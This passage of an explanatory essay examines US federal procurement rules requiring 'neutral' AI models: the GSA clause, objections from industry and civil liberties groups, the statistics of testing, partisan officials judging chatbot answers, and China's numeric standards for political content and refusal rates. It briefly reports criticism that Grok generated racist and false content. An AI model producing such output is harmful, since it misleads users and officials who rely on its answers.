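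Outside groups can only campaign against the government's choice of AI system. In September 2025, GSA made an agreement with xAI for federal use of Grok. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said in *GSA’s Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks* (2025) that Grok had generated racist and false content and did not meet the government's own standards of accuracy and neutrality. Branch wanted the administration to bar Grok from federal use immediately. The budget office's memo, which came out three months later, does not require an agency to investigate such a complaint or explain why it disagrees.

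### The administration's case

The government is spending public money on tools that will inform officials and answer citizens' questions, so it has good reason to care whether the tools favour one party. The executive order gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and historians of any party could call those pictures wrong.

Buyers also can't see most of the choices that shape a model's politics. GSA's June draft lists methods including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts, as quoted by the law firm Venable (2026). Fine-tuning would include training on a reward model's scores. An ordinary user can't find out whether a reward model marked down conservative answers, but an agency can make disclosure a condition of the sale. The Pentagon similarly defines "responsible AI" as free of "ideological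 'tuning'" that interferes with a model's answers, according to LexBlog.

Some evidence supports the worry about a left lean. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, for example, both Democrats and Republicans saw one. Such evidence is a reason to test models before the government buys them, but it doesn't show that developers put the lean there on purpose, which is what the order prohibits.

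The administration can answer the charge of censorship by saying that it is acting as a customer. The budget office's memo covers models that agencies buy and leaves regulation of private uses to other policies. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else.

### The objections, and what GSA changed

Critics from industry and civil liberties groups agreed that the standard was too vague. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that the March draft gave no way to tell ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. If a company tests its models for racial bias, as some state laws increasingly require, a federal official might regard the testing itself as ideological. The final clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that she didn't know exactly what the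 phrase meant and feared it could be code for content the government dislikes.

Contractors also objected to being held responsible for models they don't control. Many build services on another company's model, and a trade association argued in CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule and called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's "probabilistic" AI system does.

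Suppose a model gives a partisan answer to one political question in 1,000. A government test of 1,000 such questions would catch at least one partisan answer 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so a vendor required to "ensure" neutrality would probably fail, however careful it had been.

A pass mark helps, but chance still affects the result. A model that passes 95% of questions in the long run has a 38% chance of scoring below 95 on a random set of 100. If five agencies each ran their own version of this test with different questions, the chance that at least one would fail the model is about 91%. The agencies could avoid most of this problem by sharing a larger test and publishing its margin of error.

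GSA answered much of this objection when it changed "ensure" to "reasonable efforts". Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah", and told Will that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. She also noted that GSA can do only a limited amount because the executive order still binds the agencies.

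The civil liberties groups were more worried about pressure on speech. In April, EFF (2026) and its allies accused the administration of trying to "weaponize" federal purchasing to influence what AI companies develop. Maintaining a separate model for the government may be expensive, so a contract term could change the answers that all of a company's users get.

That risk depends on how vendors comply, since the government's standard will reach the public if they retrain the model but need not if they write a special system prompt for federal customers. A prompt may often be enough, judging by the balanced answers that Stray and colleagues got from GPT 5.4. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of EFF's allies, told Will that the final clause leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did, but that an official could still use it to coerce a vendor.

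A Lawfare commentary argues that every model has some bias because of its data and design, and that buyers should focus on how developers chose the data, trained the model and tested it. The budget office's list of optional disclosures already covers some of this. Agencies could make more of those disclosures compulsory without having to define neutrality.

### A judge with a stake in the answer

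The abortion answer ends by leaving the limit to legislatures, and two federal officials applying the same clause in good faith could disagree about whether that ending is neutral. Trump said in 2024 that abortion should be left to the states, so an official who shares his politics might see it as neutral, while one serving a president who wants a national right to abortion might see it as partisan.

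The problem is worse when the question concerns the government itself. Trump maintains that he won the 2020 election, although courts and election officials found no fraud that would have changed the result. An agency under him would have to decide whether a model's answer that he lost is truth-seeking or biased. In 2024 the Biden White House called some videos that seemed to show the president's decline "cheap fakes". If the same rules had existed then, an agency could have marked a model down for treating his fitness for office as an open question.

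The standard has already changed once with a new administration. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to advance equity and guard against discrimination by algorithms, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The next president could keep the current wording on "ideological dogmas" and replace its example, DEI, with one from the right. A vendor could satisfy each administration by retraining its model, but users of every party would then have reason to distrust the model.

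A state inquiry in 2025 shows how an official can treat a contested judgment as a matter of fact. In July, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative website asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Trump last, and Grok and DeepSeek put him first. Microsoft's Copilot declined to give a ranking, but Microsoft still received a letter. Bailey suggested that the companies might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law by presenting biased answers as fact, and demanded internal records about how they shaped their chatbots' output.

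Bailey cited facts in Trump's favour, such as his moving the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and brokering the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. Trump's critics cite his 2022 dinner with Nick Fuentes, a Holocaust denier. People can accept all these facts and still rank him differently, because the ranking depends on how much each fact should count. A Democratic attorney general could have sent the same letter to the makers of Grok and DeepSeek.

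The federal rules would not clearly settle the case either. The executive order allows partisan judgments that the user's prompt calls for, and this user had asked for a ranking of presidents. The Energy Department's clause says a model may not disadvantage a party unless the user explicitly requests a particular perspective, and this user had not requested one. A complete ranking has to put one president last, so it might break that clause whichever president that was.

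Bailey's evidence was also too limited to show a political lean. It consisted of one question, apparently asked once of each chatbot. He had no matching question on which Democrats might expect to do badly, and he did not check whether the chatbots applied the same criteria to every president.

Governments have ways to keep the party in power from judging such matters alone. At most three of the six members of the US Federal Election Commission may belong to the same party, and major decisions need four votes. A similar body could approve the test questions, the grader and the pass mark for federal purchases. The commission is known for deadlock, and a neutrality board might agree on very few questions. But a finding supported by members of both parties would be much harder for the losing side to dismiss.

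### China's open political standard

China doesn't claim that its standard is politically neutral. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity.

In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for these rules. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must draw at least 1,000 at random and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. Human reviewers, keyword searches and a classification model must each check the answers, so the committee requires an AI judge. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. To stop providers from blocking everything sensitive, the committee also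 requires at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

A Chinese provider knows the size of the test, the pass mark and the kinds of judge. The budget office and the Energy Department haven't specified any of these for American vendors. This makes the Chinese system more predictable, but not fair to people who disagree with the Communist Party. A classifier could apply the rules perfectly and still reject every argument for Taiwan's independence. Critics of the party also can't vote for a government that would change the rules.

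An American developer that rejects the federal terms loses government customers but can still sell the same model to everyone else, while a Chinese developer that fails the political tests can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the public.
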